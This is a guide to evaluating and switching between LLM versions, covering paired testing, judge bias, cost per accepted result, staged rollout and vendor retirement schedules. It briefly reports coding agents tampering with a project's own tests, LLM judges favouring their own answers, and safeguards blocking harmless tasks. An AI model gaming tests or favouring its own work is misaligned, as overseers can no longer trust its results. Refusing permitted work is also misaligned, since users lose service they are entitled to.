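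Software that requests a dated snapshot is safer from deliberate changes to the model, but not from faults like these. In August 2025, some Anthropic customers got worse answers from Claude Sonnet 4 even though they were requesting the same model as before.

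## Testing the new model against the old one on your own tasks

Benchmarks, votes and reviews use other people's tasks, and a model can do better on those while doing worse on a company's own. *GPT-5.6 got smarter. Then it kept acting*, by Toloka, which sells model evaluations, compares GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.6 Sol on 711 private business workflows, in which the model looks up records, applies a policy and has to leave a database in exactly the right state. Sol had beaten GPT-5.5 on seven of eight public tests of AI agents, but on the private workflows it scored 3.7 points lower at medium effort and 4.0 points lower at xhigh.

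A company can learn something useful from fewer than 711 workflows. For example, a rental agency might use a model to draft replies to tenants' emails and want to know whether to switch to the vendor's new version.

### Collecting the tasks

The best source of tasks is the agency's own inbox. Of every 1,000 emails, 900 are routine enquiries, 80 are repair requests and 20 are disputes over deposits. A badly handled dispute can cost hundreds of dollars, but a random sample of 200 emails would contain only about four disputes, too few to judge how well a model handles them. The agency therefore picks 100 routine emails, 60 repair requests and 40 disputes, at random within each group, and notes the true proportions for later.

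The choice of emails shouldn't depend on how well the earlier model did. If the agency used only emails whose drafts its staff had sent unchanged, the earlier model would have a perfect record on them, and the new model could only match it or lose. Using only emails whose drafts staff complained about favors the new model. Suppose the earlier model failed on 40 such emails but has an even chance of success on each. It would get about 20 right on a second try. If the agency ran only the new model and saw 20 successes, it would mistake them for an improvement. Both models therefore need fresh runs on every email.

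Reference answers can also favour the old model. If staff wrote them by editing that model's drafts, graders who use them will tend to reward its style.

Past failures are still worth keeping in a separate set. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends a small, fixed collection of high-value cases and known failures that a company reruns whenever the model, prompts or underlying documents change.

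### Writing the acceptance rule first

Before running anything, the agency has to decide what counts as a success. It chooses a reply that an experienced agent would send without changes. Some faults, such as promising to return a deposit, should fail a reply however good the rest of it is. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 100 coding tasks written by engineers, uses two similar rules. Failing a "blocker" caps the score, and failing a "gate" (for example, by tampering with the project's own tests) makes it zero. These rules changed the score of about one run in ten.

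The rule should also specify how strictly to mark format. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) tested successive OpenAI models on an instruction-following benchmark. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points lower than GPT-5.5 under strict marking, but only 0.04 points lower under marking that allowed small differences in format. A company would see a real regression if software reads the output, but might see none if its staff read it.

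Next, the agency decides how large a difference matters. If the new model costs more, it should be demonstrably better. If it is cheaper or faster, or if the vendor is about to withdraw the old one, it only has to be non-inferior, meaning any loss is smaller than a set margin. One way to set the margin is to divide the saving per task by the average cost of a failure. If switching saves 36 cents an email in fees and staff time, and a bad reply costs $12 on average, the agency breaks even when the new model fails 3 percentage points more often, so the margin shouldn't be wider than that.

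*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) stresses that researchers must fix the margin before seeing the data, as regulators require in medical trials. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026), a study of compressed coding models, shows why. The researchers used a margin of 3 points, about 16 of their 542 tasks, and disclose that they chose it after seeing the results. For two of the model sizes, the non-inferiority test gave a p-value of 0.051, just above the usual limit of 0.05, so a slightly wider margin would have reversed both verdicts. Someone who can't name a margin in advance can choose one using part of the data and test it on the rest, as *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) describes.

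### Running both models on equal terms

Both models should run on the same tasks, in the same harness and over the same days. Toloka collected its GPT-5.5 results in April and May and its GPT-5.6 results in July, so it can't rule out that a hidden change in OpenAI's service caused part of the gap between them. Alternating between the models, email by email, avoids this problem. In *Selecting Language Models for Social Science*, Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar (2026) also recommend testing the whole pipeline, which for the agency includes the program that looks up the tenant's lease.

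Comparing models at the same effort level isn't always fair, because the same setting can have different effects in different models. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol at low effort beat GPT-5.5 at high effort on Agents' Last Exam in the same harness. In Toloka's test, moving from medium to xhigh raised GPT-5.6 Terra's score by 2.5 points but Sol's by only 0.2. The agency can try each model at the two or three levels it would be willing to pay for.

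The old model also has an advantage because staff have spent months adjusting prompts to suit it. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) measured how much the prompt can matter when a model judges whether a document is relevant to a search. With one prompt, GPT-5 Mini got wrong 28.0% of the judgements that GPT-4o Mini got right, compared with 11.5% with another prompt.

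The agency therefore makes two comparisons. In the first, it gives the new model the existing prompts, which shows what would happen if it switched today. In the second, someone spends one day improving the prompts for the new model and another improving them for the old one. If only the new model's prompts were improved, the agency would credit the new model with gains from prompt changes that might have helped the old one just as much.

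Adjusting the prompts requires a separate set of practice emails, since prompts fitted to the 200 test emails will work better on those emails than on next month's inbox. *Prompt Migration* (2025) describes a similar split at the software company Tursio, where staff rewrite failing prompts until they pass one set of tests, then run a separate set to check that the existing workload still runs properly. Tursio's first change of model took a couple of months, and this procedure cut the time to a couple of weeks.

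### Grading blind

Someone who isn't grading removes the models' names, puts all the replies in the same layout and shuffles them. This keeps graders from favouring the model they expect to win, but they may still disagree with each other. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), two language researchers compared 400 pairs of answers and reached the same verdict on only 266. The agency should have two people grade some of the same replies to find out how much its own graders differ.

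Automatic graders also need checking. The ExpertCrowd-SWE researchers accept a task's grader only if it gives full marks to the engineer's own solution and zero to an unchanged project. In *The Ed-o-meter*, a home-made test of 17 models on 28 tasks, Yau (2026) used a program that searched vegetarian recipes for forbidden ingredients. It failed three models whose recipes were meat-free, because the recipes mentioned those ingredients only to rule them out or to warn about labels. Safeguards also blocked four harmless debugging tasks before Claude Opus 5 produced any output, which lowered its coding score to 43%. Blocked requests need their own column in the results, since a fallback model may solve them.

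Running two models five times on each of 200 emails produces 2,000 replies, so the agency may want a language model to do most of the grading. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, tested how fair such judges are. Eight models answered 620 questions from practising doctors, and each model then ranked all eight unlabelled answers to each question. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other judges did. All eight favoured their own answers, including models whose answers were among the weakest. A marking rubric didn't remove the bias, and revealing which model wrote each answer reduced it only slightly. Hiding the models' names therefore controls for brand loyalty in human graders, but it doesn't stop a model from preferring its own kind of answer.

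Awuni and colleagues found that judges also favour other models from their own family, by 3.4 to 8.4 points. Changing the make-up of the judging panel altered 18.5% of the outcomes. However, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, found no overall self-preference in the one model that both wrote and judged summaries. Still, it takes little effort to choose a judge from a company that makes neither of the models under test.

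Length is a bigger worry in an upgrade because a new version may write more. In the study by Zarei and colleagues, the longer summary won 74% of the comparisons that had a winner. When the researchers held all the summaries to a fixed length, the slightly longer one won only 57%. Some of the original advantage may have been deserved, since a longer summary can be more complete. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tried to separate length from quality by padding answers without improving them. Three of the judges preferred the padded versions, while Claude slightly preferred the originals. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found almost no length bias in 21 judges on one benchmark, but the researchers warn against generalising from this result. The agency can run the padding test on its own judge in an hour.

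Swapping the order of the two answers can also reverse a judge's verdict. Across the judges in *Who Judges Matters*, 55.4% of verdicts reversed. Zarei and colleagues found rates between 24% and 53%, depending on the judge and the layout of the prompt. Letting the judge declare a tie and making it assess each criterion before deciding cut the disagreement by 44% to 65%. The agency should do both, and show the judge every pair in both orders.

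A small bias can easily produce a false gain. Suppose both models write acceptable replies 75% of the time, and the judge passes 95% of those. It also passes 30% of the earlier model's bad replies, but 50% of the new model's, because they are longer and sound more thorough. The judge's pass rates are then

0.95 × 75% + 0.30 × 25% = 78.75% for the earlier model, and

0.95 × 75% + 0.50 × 25% = 83.75% for the new one.

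The new model appears to be five points better when it is no better. To catch this, people have to grade a random sample of each model's replies, so that the agency can see how often the automatic judge is wrong about each. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate version of this check, used to replace the model behind a question-answering service that handles 5.3 million interactions a month. The method corrects automatic grades using a limited number of human judgements.

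### Comparing the models in pairs

Say that the agency begins with one graded reply from each model to each email:

| | New model succeeds | New model fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Earlier model succeeds** | 135 | 15 |
| **Earlier model fails** | 25 | 25 |

The new model succeeds on 160 emails (80%) and the earlier one on 150 (75%). Only the 40 emails on which their results differ help the agency judge which is better. The new model succeeds on 25 of these and the earlier one on 15. If the models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen about 15% of the time, according to McNemar's test.

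An interval is more useful than a p-value here because it gives the range of differences that fit the data. If *n* is the number of tasks, *b* the number that only the earlier model solved and *c* the number that only the new one solved, the difference *d* and its standard error are

*d* = (*c* − *b*) / *n*

SE = √(*b* + *c* − (*c* − *b*)² / *n*) / *n*

and the 95% interval is *d* ± 1.96 × SE. For the agency,

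*d* = (25 − 15) / 200 = 5 points

SE = √(40 − 100/200) / 200 = 3.1 points

so the interval runs from about −1 to +11 points. It includes zero, so the agency hasn't shown that the new model is better. But the bottom of the interval, −1.2, is above −3, so the new model does meet the 3-point non-inferiority margin. If it costs less, it passes. If it costs more, the case for it is unproven.

Had the agency not paired the results by email and compared only the two percentages, the interval would have run from about −3.2 to +13.2, and the new model would have narrowly failed. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls the extra precision from pairing "free", because the same questions tend to be hard for different models. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, found that in 40 comparisons from a public leaderboard, the paired method typically needed less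 than half as many questions as the unpaired one.

Whether a result supports switching models can depend on which one the customer already uses. In ExpertCrowd-SWE, Claude Opus 5.5 led GPT-6 Astra by 3.6 points, with an interval from −1.4 to +9.7. An Astra user with a 3-point margin can treat Opus as non-inferior, because the interval puts Opus at most 1.4 points behind. An Opus user with the same margin can't conclude the same about Astra, which might be as much as 9.7 points worse.

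Non-inferiority also doesn't show how a new model performs on individual emails. The new model failed on 15 of the 150 emails the earlier model got right, or 10%. Sheng and Lu (2026) call this percentage the negative flip rate in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*.

Figures that come from different sets of tasks are much harder to interpret. For example, Fronset's *A Newer Model Version Can Be Less Reliable on the First Attempt* reports that the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a usable first answer on 98.5% of 22,204 attempts, and its successor, Sonnet 5.5, on 97.8% of 5,793. Fronset, which sells a service that routes requests to models, concludes that the newer version isn't automatically the safer one. With so many attempts, chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap if the attempts are independent.

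But Fronset doesn't name the kinds of work involved, so we can't tell whether the two models handled similar requests. Suppose both models succeed on 99% of short requests and 95% of long ones. If 12.5% of Sonnet 4.6's requests were long and 30% of Sonnet 5.5's were, their success rates would be exactly 98.5% and 97.8%, even though the models perform equally well. Fronset also counts an answer as usable if it needed no repair or retry, whether or not it was correct. The figures give Sonnet 4.6 users a good reason to measure retries when they test Sonnet 5.5, but they don't establish that the newer model is worse.

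### How many tasks it takes

The agency might wonder whether a bigger test would have shown that the new model is better. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of *d*, when the models disagree on a share *q* of the tasks, it needs about

*n* = 7.85 × (*q* − *d*²) / *d*²

tasks, where 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², the usual allowance for a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 20% risk of missing the gain. The models disagreed on 40 of the 200 emails, so *q* is 0.20. For a true gain of 5 points,

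*n* = 7.85 × (0.20 − 0.0025) / 0.0025 ≈ 620.

Smaller gains need far more tasks:

| True gain | Models disagree on 10% of tasks | Models disagree on 20% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 8 points | 115 | 240 |
| 5 points | 310 | 620 |
| 3 points | 860 | 1,740 |

Showing non-inferiority takes just as much work when the new model is no better than the old one. With a 3-point margin and 20% disagreement, two equally good models would need about 1,740 tasks. The agency passed with 200 only because the new model happened to be ahead. *Stateful CARS* (2026) reports a test with 15 tasks and a 10-point margin, in which four of six versions of the experiment failed to show non-inferiority simply because the interval was wider than the margin. Such a failure means the test was too small and isn't evidence that the new system is worse.

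Kotawala found the same weakness in published rankings, where 11 of the 40 leaderboard comparisons had too few questions to reliably detect a gap of the size shown. Some popular sample-size calculators can also give the wrong number when people apply a common correction for pairing. In Kotawala's example, this produces 515 tasks instead of the correct 1,028.

If the agency took ten emails from each of 62 tenants, emails from the same tenant would resemble each other, and a confidence interval calculated as if all 620 were independent would be too narrow. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the true standard error was three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent. The agency could instead take one email per tenant or use a formula that treats each tenant as a group. The Python library described in *evalci* (2026) can apply such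 a formula.

The agency can check the whole procedure with little effort by comparing the earlier model with itself, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) recommends. If it grades two batches of replies from the same model and finds a clear winner, something is wrong with the grading or the statistics.

### Telling a regression from bad luck

A model can give different answers to the same email, so some of the 15 lost emails may be due to chance. If both models get an email right 80% of the time, there is a 16% chance (0.8 × 0.2) that the earlier one succeeds and the new one fails in a single run. If 60 of the 200 emails are like that, about ten will look like regressions and another ten like fixes, even though the two models are equally accurate on them.

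Xu and Wu gave 900 questions to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 50 times each, and counted a change as reliable only if it passed a statistical test and moved the success rate by at least 20 points. Every comparison between models showed both reliable gains and reliable regressions. In olympiad mathematics, GPT-5.5 scored 7.3 points higher than GPT-5.4 but did reliably worse on 6% of the problems. On instruction following, it gained 1.9 points but did worse on 8.3% of the questions.

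A single run would have shown 175 apparent regressions, of which only 87 were reliable, and would have missed more than half of the 202 reliable ones. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) found a similar problem with smaller models, where a single run missed 42% of the real changes and wrongly flagged 25% of the unchanged questions as changed.

Fifty runs per email would be excessive for the agency. It can run every email five times with each model, then run the doubtful ones ten more times with each. Only the ten later runs should count in the second step, because bad luck in the first five may have made an email look doubtful. If the old model succeeds in nine of the ten runs and the new model in three, the difference is very probably real (p = 0.02 by Fisher's exact test). A difference of nine to six could easily be chance (p = 0.30). With 15 emails to check, even a p-value of 0.02 will occasionally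 be a false alarm, so the agency should treat borderline cases as uncertain.

Repeated runs also make the overall comparison more precise, up to a point. The agency calculates each model's success rate on each email, subtracts one from the other, and divides the standard deviation of the 200 differences by √200 to get the standard error. It shouldn't treat 1,000 runs as 1,000 separate tasks. In one of Miller's examples with 198 questions, going from one run per question to ten lowers the smallest detectable gain from 13.2 points to 7.5. After five runs, though, adding tasks usually helps more than adding runs. In ExpertCrowd-SWE, with five runs per task, the choice of tasks contributed two to ten times as much uncertainty as the variation between runs.

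The runs also show which model is more consistent. Astra earned full marks on all five runs for 15 of the benchmark's tasks, compared with nine for Opus 5.5. But Opus earned full marks at least once on 47 tasks, compared with 36 for Astra. Someone who can check several attempts might prefer Opus, while someone who needs the first attempt to be right might prefer Astra.

### Reading the regressions and counting their cost

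The agency should read every reply on its list of regressions. Toloka's staff read all 153 workflows where GPT-5.5 succeeded and GPT-5.6 reliably failed, or the other way round. In two-thirds of the regressions, the new model did something extra, such as opening a duplicate ticket, or wrote a wrong value. It almost never failed to find the information. Prompting it to search more carefully would therefore have helped very little, while a check for duplicate records might have prevented many of the failures.

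Different faults need different remedies. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a small trial of successive Claude models in which one wrote JavaScript where the task called for Python and another wrapped its answers in extra data. A line in the prompt might correct the first fault, and a few lines of code might strip out the extra data. The 25 fixes are also worth reading, since some may be lucky guesses or grading mistakes.

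There is no reliable shortcut for finding the regressions. Sheng and Lu tried to predict them from signals such as the model's confidence, but no signal worked best across all tasks and updates. Most of these signals also require access to a model's internal workings, which customers of OpenAI or Anthropic don't have. For jobs too long to repeat, such as a month-long software project, testing mostly means reading through the model's work. Kapoor and colleagues advise recording every time a person had to step in.

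Next the agency sorts the results by type of email and adds the cost of a failure:

| Type of email | Share of real work | Earlier model | New model | Cost of a failure | Effect per 1,000 emails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine enquiry | 90% | 80 of 100 | 92 of 100 | $2 | $216 saved |
| Repair request | 8% | 45 of 60 | 48 of 60 | $30 | $120 saved |
| Deposit dispute | 2% | 25 of 40 | 20 of 40 | $400 | $1,000 lost |

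Each figure in the last column is the number of emails of that type multiplied by the change in the failure rate and the cost of a failure. For disputes, that is 20 × 12.5% × $400. Weighted by the agency's real mix of emails, the new model is 11 points more accurate than the old one, more than double the unweighted gain on the test. Switching would still leave the agency $664 worse off for every 1,000 emails.

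An overall average can hide a decline in the one category that decides which model to use. GPT-5.5 beat GPT-5.4 by 2.3 points on the general knowledge questions that Xu and Wu used, but scored 3.2 points lower on the medical ones. In Cacioli's study, a new version of Llama got worse at physics, and a new version of Qwen got worse at law.

The loss on disputes may be due to chance. Of the 40 disputes, the earlier model alone solved eight and the new one alone solved three, which gives an interval from −28 to +3 points for the change in the solve rate. The agency could collect about 130 disputes, enough to detect a loss of the observed size if it is real. Or it could keep disputes on the earlier model while the vendor still offers it and move everything else, which would save $336 per 1,000 emails.

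### Using the test more than once

People are tempted to adjust the prompt and try again after a disappointing result. If the new model is worse than the old one by exactly the allowed margin, each attempt has a 2.5% chance of passing by luck. Ten independent attempts would have a 22% chance of producing at least one pass. Attempts on the same 200 emails aren't independent, but they create another problem because each adjustment fits the prompt more closely to those emails. Checking the results every evening and stopping at the first good one also gives the model repeated chances to pass. Kotawala found that a method designed to stay valid however often someone checks the results needs roughly twice the usual threshold of evidence.

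The agency can look at its practice emails as often as it likes, but it should use the test set only once per decision. Vrdoljak and colleagues similarly keep 76 of their 100 tasks private so that the answers don't end up in training data. The agency keeps receiving emails, so it can draw 200 new ones when the next model comes out. The old test emails can then become practice material, and any that exposed a serious mistake belong in the fixed regression set.

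## Cost, speed and the steps of switching over

The rental agency's test included the cost of each model's mistakes but not the cost of running the models. Vendors quote the running cost per million tokens, which is a poor guide to the final bill.

### Why the price per token misleads

Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, twice the rates for Opus 5.5. A customer's bill may not double, because it also depends on how many tokens each model uses and how many of them are discounted.

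In long jobs, software sends the whole conversation back to the model at every step, so most of the input is text that the model has already processed. Vendors keep this text in a cache and charge much less to read it again. Franzen lists the same price for cached input on both Claude models, $0.20 per million tokens. Suppose a coding job uses 10 million tokens of cached input, 200,000 of new input and 100,000 of output:

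| | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Cached input | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| New input, including the charge for storing it | $2.00 | $1.00 |
| Output | $4.00 | $2.00 |
| Total | $8.00 | $5.00 |

For the same tokens, Fable costs 60% more. If it used half as many, the job would cost $4 and Fable would be the cheaper model. But if a change in the customer's software stopped the cache from working, the job would cost $85.60 on Fable. This mix of input and output isn't unusual. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* reports about the same ratio for the firm's whole index, with 28.3 billion input tokens and 275 million output tokens.

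The same task can use a different number of tokens depending on the model and effort level. Hallie (2026), in *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*, explains that the effort level controls how many files Claude reads, how many tools it uses, how many steps it takes and how long it reasons. New models may also split text into tokens differently. According to *The best Claude model for coding depends on the task*, a guide for developers, Claude models from version 4.7 onwards use about 30% more tokens for the same text. If the list price per token stays the same, sending the same contract costs about 30% more.

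Prices can also change soon after a buyer has compared them. Google charged an introductory price of $2 and $10 per million tokens for Gemini 4 Carbon until November 30 and has charged $4 and $20 since, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*. OpenAI's chart for Agents' Last Exam, which shows Carbon and GPT-6.2 Astra costing about the same per task, dates from before the increase. If OpenAI used the prices in effect at the time, Carbon now costs roughly twice as much as Astra on that test.

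### Cost per accepted result

What a buyer really wants to know is the cost of a result that is good enough to use. If *m* is the model's cost per attempt, *r* the cost of reviewing an attempt and *a* the share of attempts that the reviewer accepts, then

cost per accepted result = (*m* + *r*) / *a*.

Dividing by *a* accounts for retries. A model whose work is accepted 60% of the time needs an average of 1 / 0.6, or about 1.7, attempts, and the user pays for the model and the review for each attempt.

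Suppose the earlier model costs $1 an attempt and reviewers accept 60% of its work, while the new one costs $5 and reviewers accept 75%:

| Review cost per attempt | Earlier model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | $10.00 | $13.33 |
| $15 | $26.67 | $26.67 |
| $20 | $35.00 | $33.33 |

With $20 of review, the new model is cheaper although it costs five times as much to run, because it wastes less of the reviewer's time. With $5 of review it is dearer. The break-even point is

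*r* = (*a*ₒ*m*ₙ − *a*ₙ*m*ₒ) / (*a*ₙ − *a*ₒ) = (0.60 × 5 − 0.75 × 1) / 0.15 = $15,

where *o* stands for the old model and *n* for the new one. That is 15 minutes for someone whose time costs $60 an hour. The new model would suit a lawyer who reads every line of a draft, but not a shop assistant who glances at a product description.

Changing the effort level can alter the answer. According to the same developers' guide, running Sonnet 5 at medium effort in Anthropic's internal tests lowered its score on long coding jobs by about two points and halved the cost. If the new model in the example behaved like that, it would cost $2.50 an attempt with 73% accepted. With $5 of review per attempt, each accepted result would cost $10.27, almost the same as with the earlier model. With $20 of review, it would cost $30.82.

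The formula assumes that another attempt is as likely to succeed as the last. Often it isn't, as Sol's repeated failures on SRE-Bench showed. Someone who knows this may try the model once and redo bad results by hand. The earlier formula for repair time then applies to money as well. If the work costs *H* by hand, the expected cost is

*m* + *r* + (1 − *a*)*H*.

If review costs $5 and doing the work by hand costs $60, the earlier model costs 1 + 5 + 0.4 × 60 = $30 and the new one costs 5 + 5 + 0.25 × 60 = $25. The new model is now cheaper even when review is quick. Review costs the same for both models here, so it doesn't affect the comparison, and the new model is cheaper whenever the work costs more than $26.67 to do by hand. A buyer therefore needs to know what staff do with a bad result before calculating anything.

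### Measured costs for Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra

Anthropic's own figures include a case where the model with the higher token price cost less per task. Franzen reports that on the coding benchmark FrontierCode 2.0, Fable 5.2 at high effort cost an average of $6.72 per task and Opus 5.5 at max effort cost $12.82, for nearly the same score (45.3% and 45.5%). Opus's token price is half of Fable's, so it must have used far more tokens. Dividing cost by score gives about $15 of model spending per fully successful task for Fable and $28 for Opus, though this is a rough measure because FrontierCode also gives partial credit.

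Fable scored lower at max effort, which costs $44.70 per task, than the 49.1% it reached at xhigh. By the same rough measure, a fully successful task at max effort costs more than $91.

These figures don't show that Fable is cheaper for ordinary work, because the tasks are hard and Opus was running at its most expensive setting. Anthropic recommends medium effort for most work with Opus, but Franzen gives no cost for that setting.

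Fable 5.2 looks much worse on cost and speed in Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, where it averages 44.1 minutes and $26.54 per task at max effort, compared with about $4 for GPT-6.2 Astra. It is the most expensive of the 73 models in the firm's cost comparison and nearly the slowest, and it writes almost four times as many output tokens as the median model.

Fable scores 65 on the index and Astra 62. If those scores were acceptance rates, which they aren't, the break-even formula would give a review cost of about $460. Checking each attempt would have to cost that much before three more successes per hundred were worth the extra $22.54. Few jobs cost that much to review, so a buyer considering Fable at max effort should have evidence of a much larger gain on their own work.

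The average cost also depends on the tasks in the index. In August, Artificial Analysis put Fable 5's average cost at $2.75 per task, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. The firm has since made the tasks harder, so the rise to $26.54 doesn't mean that Fable became ten times as expensive to use.

### Paying for speed

Speed matters most when someone is waiting. At max effort, Fable 5.2 takes nearly four minutes to begin its answer, which is too slow for a phone agent with a customer on the line but doesn't matter for a report that runs overnight. Mowshowitz quotes advice from Anthropic's developer blog to start with the smaller Sonnet 5.5, at low or medium effort, when a person is waiting for the reply.

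Anthropic also sells a fast mode for Fable 5.2, which is up to 2.5 times as fast at twice the token price. On the index's average task, it would cut the time from 44 minutes to about 18 at best and add about $26.50 to the cost. For an employer who pays $60 an hour, the 26 minutes saved are worth about $26, which roughly offsets the extra cost, but only if the employee would do nothing else while waiting, and most people would start another task.

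Slow runs delay the whole team when the work comes in stages. If a reviewer rejects a result after a 44-minute run, the next attempt may not be ready until after lunch. A model that takes ten minutes allows several rounds of correction in a morning, which may improve the final result more than a first-try acceptance rate a few points higher.

### Replacing a model or adding one

Customers can use different models for different work. Anthropic advises starting with Opus 5.5 and keeping Fable 5.2 for the hardest projects. According to Mowshowitz, the company also suggests Haiku 5.5, the smallest current Claude model, for simple high-volume work such as sorting and extraction. This advice is easier to believe because Anthropic would earn more per token if everyone used Fable.

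Routing means sending each request to the most suitable of several models. One way to do this is to try every task on the cheap model first and send its failures to the expensive one. Suppose the two models from the example above handle 100 tasks this way, with one attempt each, and a program checks the results at no cost. The cheap model's attempts cost $100 and running its 40 failures on the new model costs $200, for a total of $300. Giving all 100 tasks to the new model costs $500. Routing also produces at least as many good results, since the new model attempts every task the cheap model failed.

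If a person has to review every attempt at $20, the same arrangement costs 100 × $21 + 40 × $25 = $3,100, compared with $2,500 for sending everything to the new model. Passing failures to the new model therefore works best for tasks that a program can check. For other work, someone has to sort the tasks in advance, as the rental agency can do with deposit disputes. Franzen describes a third arrangement, in which a cheaper model does the job and calls Fable when it gets stuck. This helps only if the cheaper model can detect that it is stuck.

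Each extra model needs its own prompts, its own tests whenever it changes and someone to watch for its retirement date. Suppose this takes a developer one day a month and costs $600. Routing in the automatically checked example saves $2 per task, so it pays for itself above 300 tasks a month. The agency would have saved $336 per 1,000 emails by moving everything except disputes to the new model. If the agency receives 1,000 emails a month, the saving doesn't cover the upkeep, and it should stay with the earlier model for now.

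For one person, even choosing a model can cost more than it saves. At $60 an hour, a minute of thought costs $1, which is more than many short requests cost on any model. Mowshowitz, a heavy user of these models, finds Anthropic's advice reasonable for large workloads but thinks that at a small scale, avoiding decisions about models and effort levels matters more.

### What tends to break

A customer who decides to switch should expect some faults that no benchmark measures. Private DevOps' *The change, and the date that matters* (2026), a company's guide to OpenAI's retirements, warns that response times, refusals, output format and tool calls can all change without causing an error in the logs, so a company may learn of the problem weeks later from a customer. The table lists common faults and a way to look for each:

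| What changes | Example | How to look for it |
|---|---|---|
| Output format | The new model writes dates differently or adds a sentence before the data | Run the program that reads the output on several hundred new replies |
| Tool calls | With Gemini 3 models, a tool result that doesn't match the model's request usually leads to an empty reply | Count empty replies |
| Settings | Gemini 4 models reject the old numeric limit on reasoning | Send one request of every kind |
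| Refusals | A safeguard blocks a harmless question and nobody has set up a fallback | Count refusals separately from wrong answers |
| Length | More reasoning uses up the length limit or the waiting time that the software allows | Compare how many replies stop early |
| Caching | Gemini 4 models no longer accept the old instructions for storing text | Check what share of the input gets the cached price |

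The Gemini examples come from Google Cloud, which sells Google's models to businesses. For Gemini 4, it tells businesses to put the unchanging part of a prompt at the beginning, because automatic caching works on the opening text. A business that moves the customer's name to the top of a prompt can lose the caching discount on everything after it.

Settings can also disappear. Many developers set a low "temperature" to make a model's answers less random. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* states that the latest version of its API returns an error if a request includes this setting at all, and recommends controlling the model's behaviour through the prompt. A company that relied on temperature for nearly identical answers should measure how much the new model's answers vary.

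Fine-tuned models, which a customer has trained further on its own examples, are the hardest to replace. Google Cloud's customers have to repeat that training for a new version, though Google advises testing the new model without it first. OpenAI retires a customer's fine-tuned model together with the model it was built on, and from January 6, 2027, even existing customers won't be able to start new training jobs on its self-service platform. A company that depends on such a model may need to get the same results from prompts and examples, which could take much longer than changing a model name.

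### Switching in stages

The paired test from the previous section shows whether the new model can do the work. It can't show everything that will go wrong with live requests, so the agency should move over gradually:

1. Fix the exact versions. The agency requests both models by their full names and stores each name with its prompts, effort level and length limits, so that it can restore the old set-up all at once. It avoids names such as "latest". Google pointed its gemini-flash-latest name at one model in January 2026 and at another in May.
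2. Run the new model unseen. For two weeks, both models receive every email, but staff see only the earlier model's drafts. If the new model can change records or send messages, it must work on a dummy copy of those systems. The agency pays for two models during this time, and most of the faults in the table above will appear without affecting a tenant.
3. Write down when to switch back. The agency does this before anyone relies on the new drafts, and checks that switching back actually works.
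4. Move a small share of the traffic. The agency assigns whole tenants to one model or the other, so that nobody gets two different styles in the same exchange.
5. Compare the two groups. Google Cloud suggests counting how often people override or edit each model's output. The agency can add complaints, refusals, response times and the cost per accepted reply.
6. Move the rest in two or three steps, and keep the old set-up ready for as long as the vendor offers the old model.

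Companies with many users also need a load test, which checks that the new model can handle the expected number of requests at once. Google Cloud advises running this test before the model receives any live traffic, and asking the security and compliance teams for approval early. Anthropic, for example, by default requires customers of its Fable models to let it keep their data for 30 days for safety monitoring, which a clinic's contracts might not allow.

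The share of traffic to move in the fourth step depends on the total volume. With 1,000 emails a month, a 5% share is 50 emails, and a fault that spoils one reply in 100 has a 39% chance of appearing at least once among them. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 300 emails, or nearly a third of the agency's traffic for a month. A company with a million requests a day can run the same test in minutes with a far smaller share.

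The rule for switching back also has to allow for chance. Suppose staff accept 75% of both models' drafts, and the agency compares 200 emails handled by the new model with 800 handled by the old one. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.75 × 0.25 / 200 + 0.75 × 0.25 / 800) = 3.4 points.

If the agency switches back whenever the new model is more than 3 points behind, it will reject an equally good model about one time in five. With a limit of 8 points, it will do so about one time in 100. The agency could therefore use the 8-point limit for the overall rate and switch back at once after a single serious fault, such as promising to return a deposit. It could use the paired test, which is far more precise, to check for smaller differences.

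When live results are much worse than the test predicted, Google Cloud advises treating this as a gap in the test, adding the missing kinds of request and running the test again before going further.

### Retirement dates

Everything so far assumes that the customer can keep the earlier model, but vendors withdraw models on a schedule. Anthropic tells its users that it has historically deprecated most models around a year after release. (To deprecate a model is to announce that it will be withdrawn.) The vendors' rules differ:

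| Vendor | Notice | Requests after the date | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | At least 60 days | Fail | Claude Opus 4.5: notice on November 23, 2026, withdrawal on January 22, 2027 |
| OpenAI | At least 6 months for general models, 3 for specialised versions, sometimes 2 weeks for previews | Fail | GPT-5 and o3: notice on June 11, 2026, withdrawal on December 11 |
| Google (Gemini API) | About four weeks or less in several recent cases | Often go to a newer model | Gemini 4 Argon: notice on December 1, 2026, replacement on December 15 |

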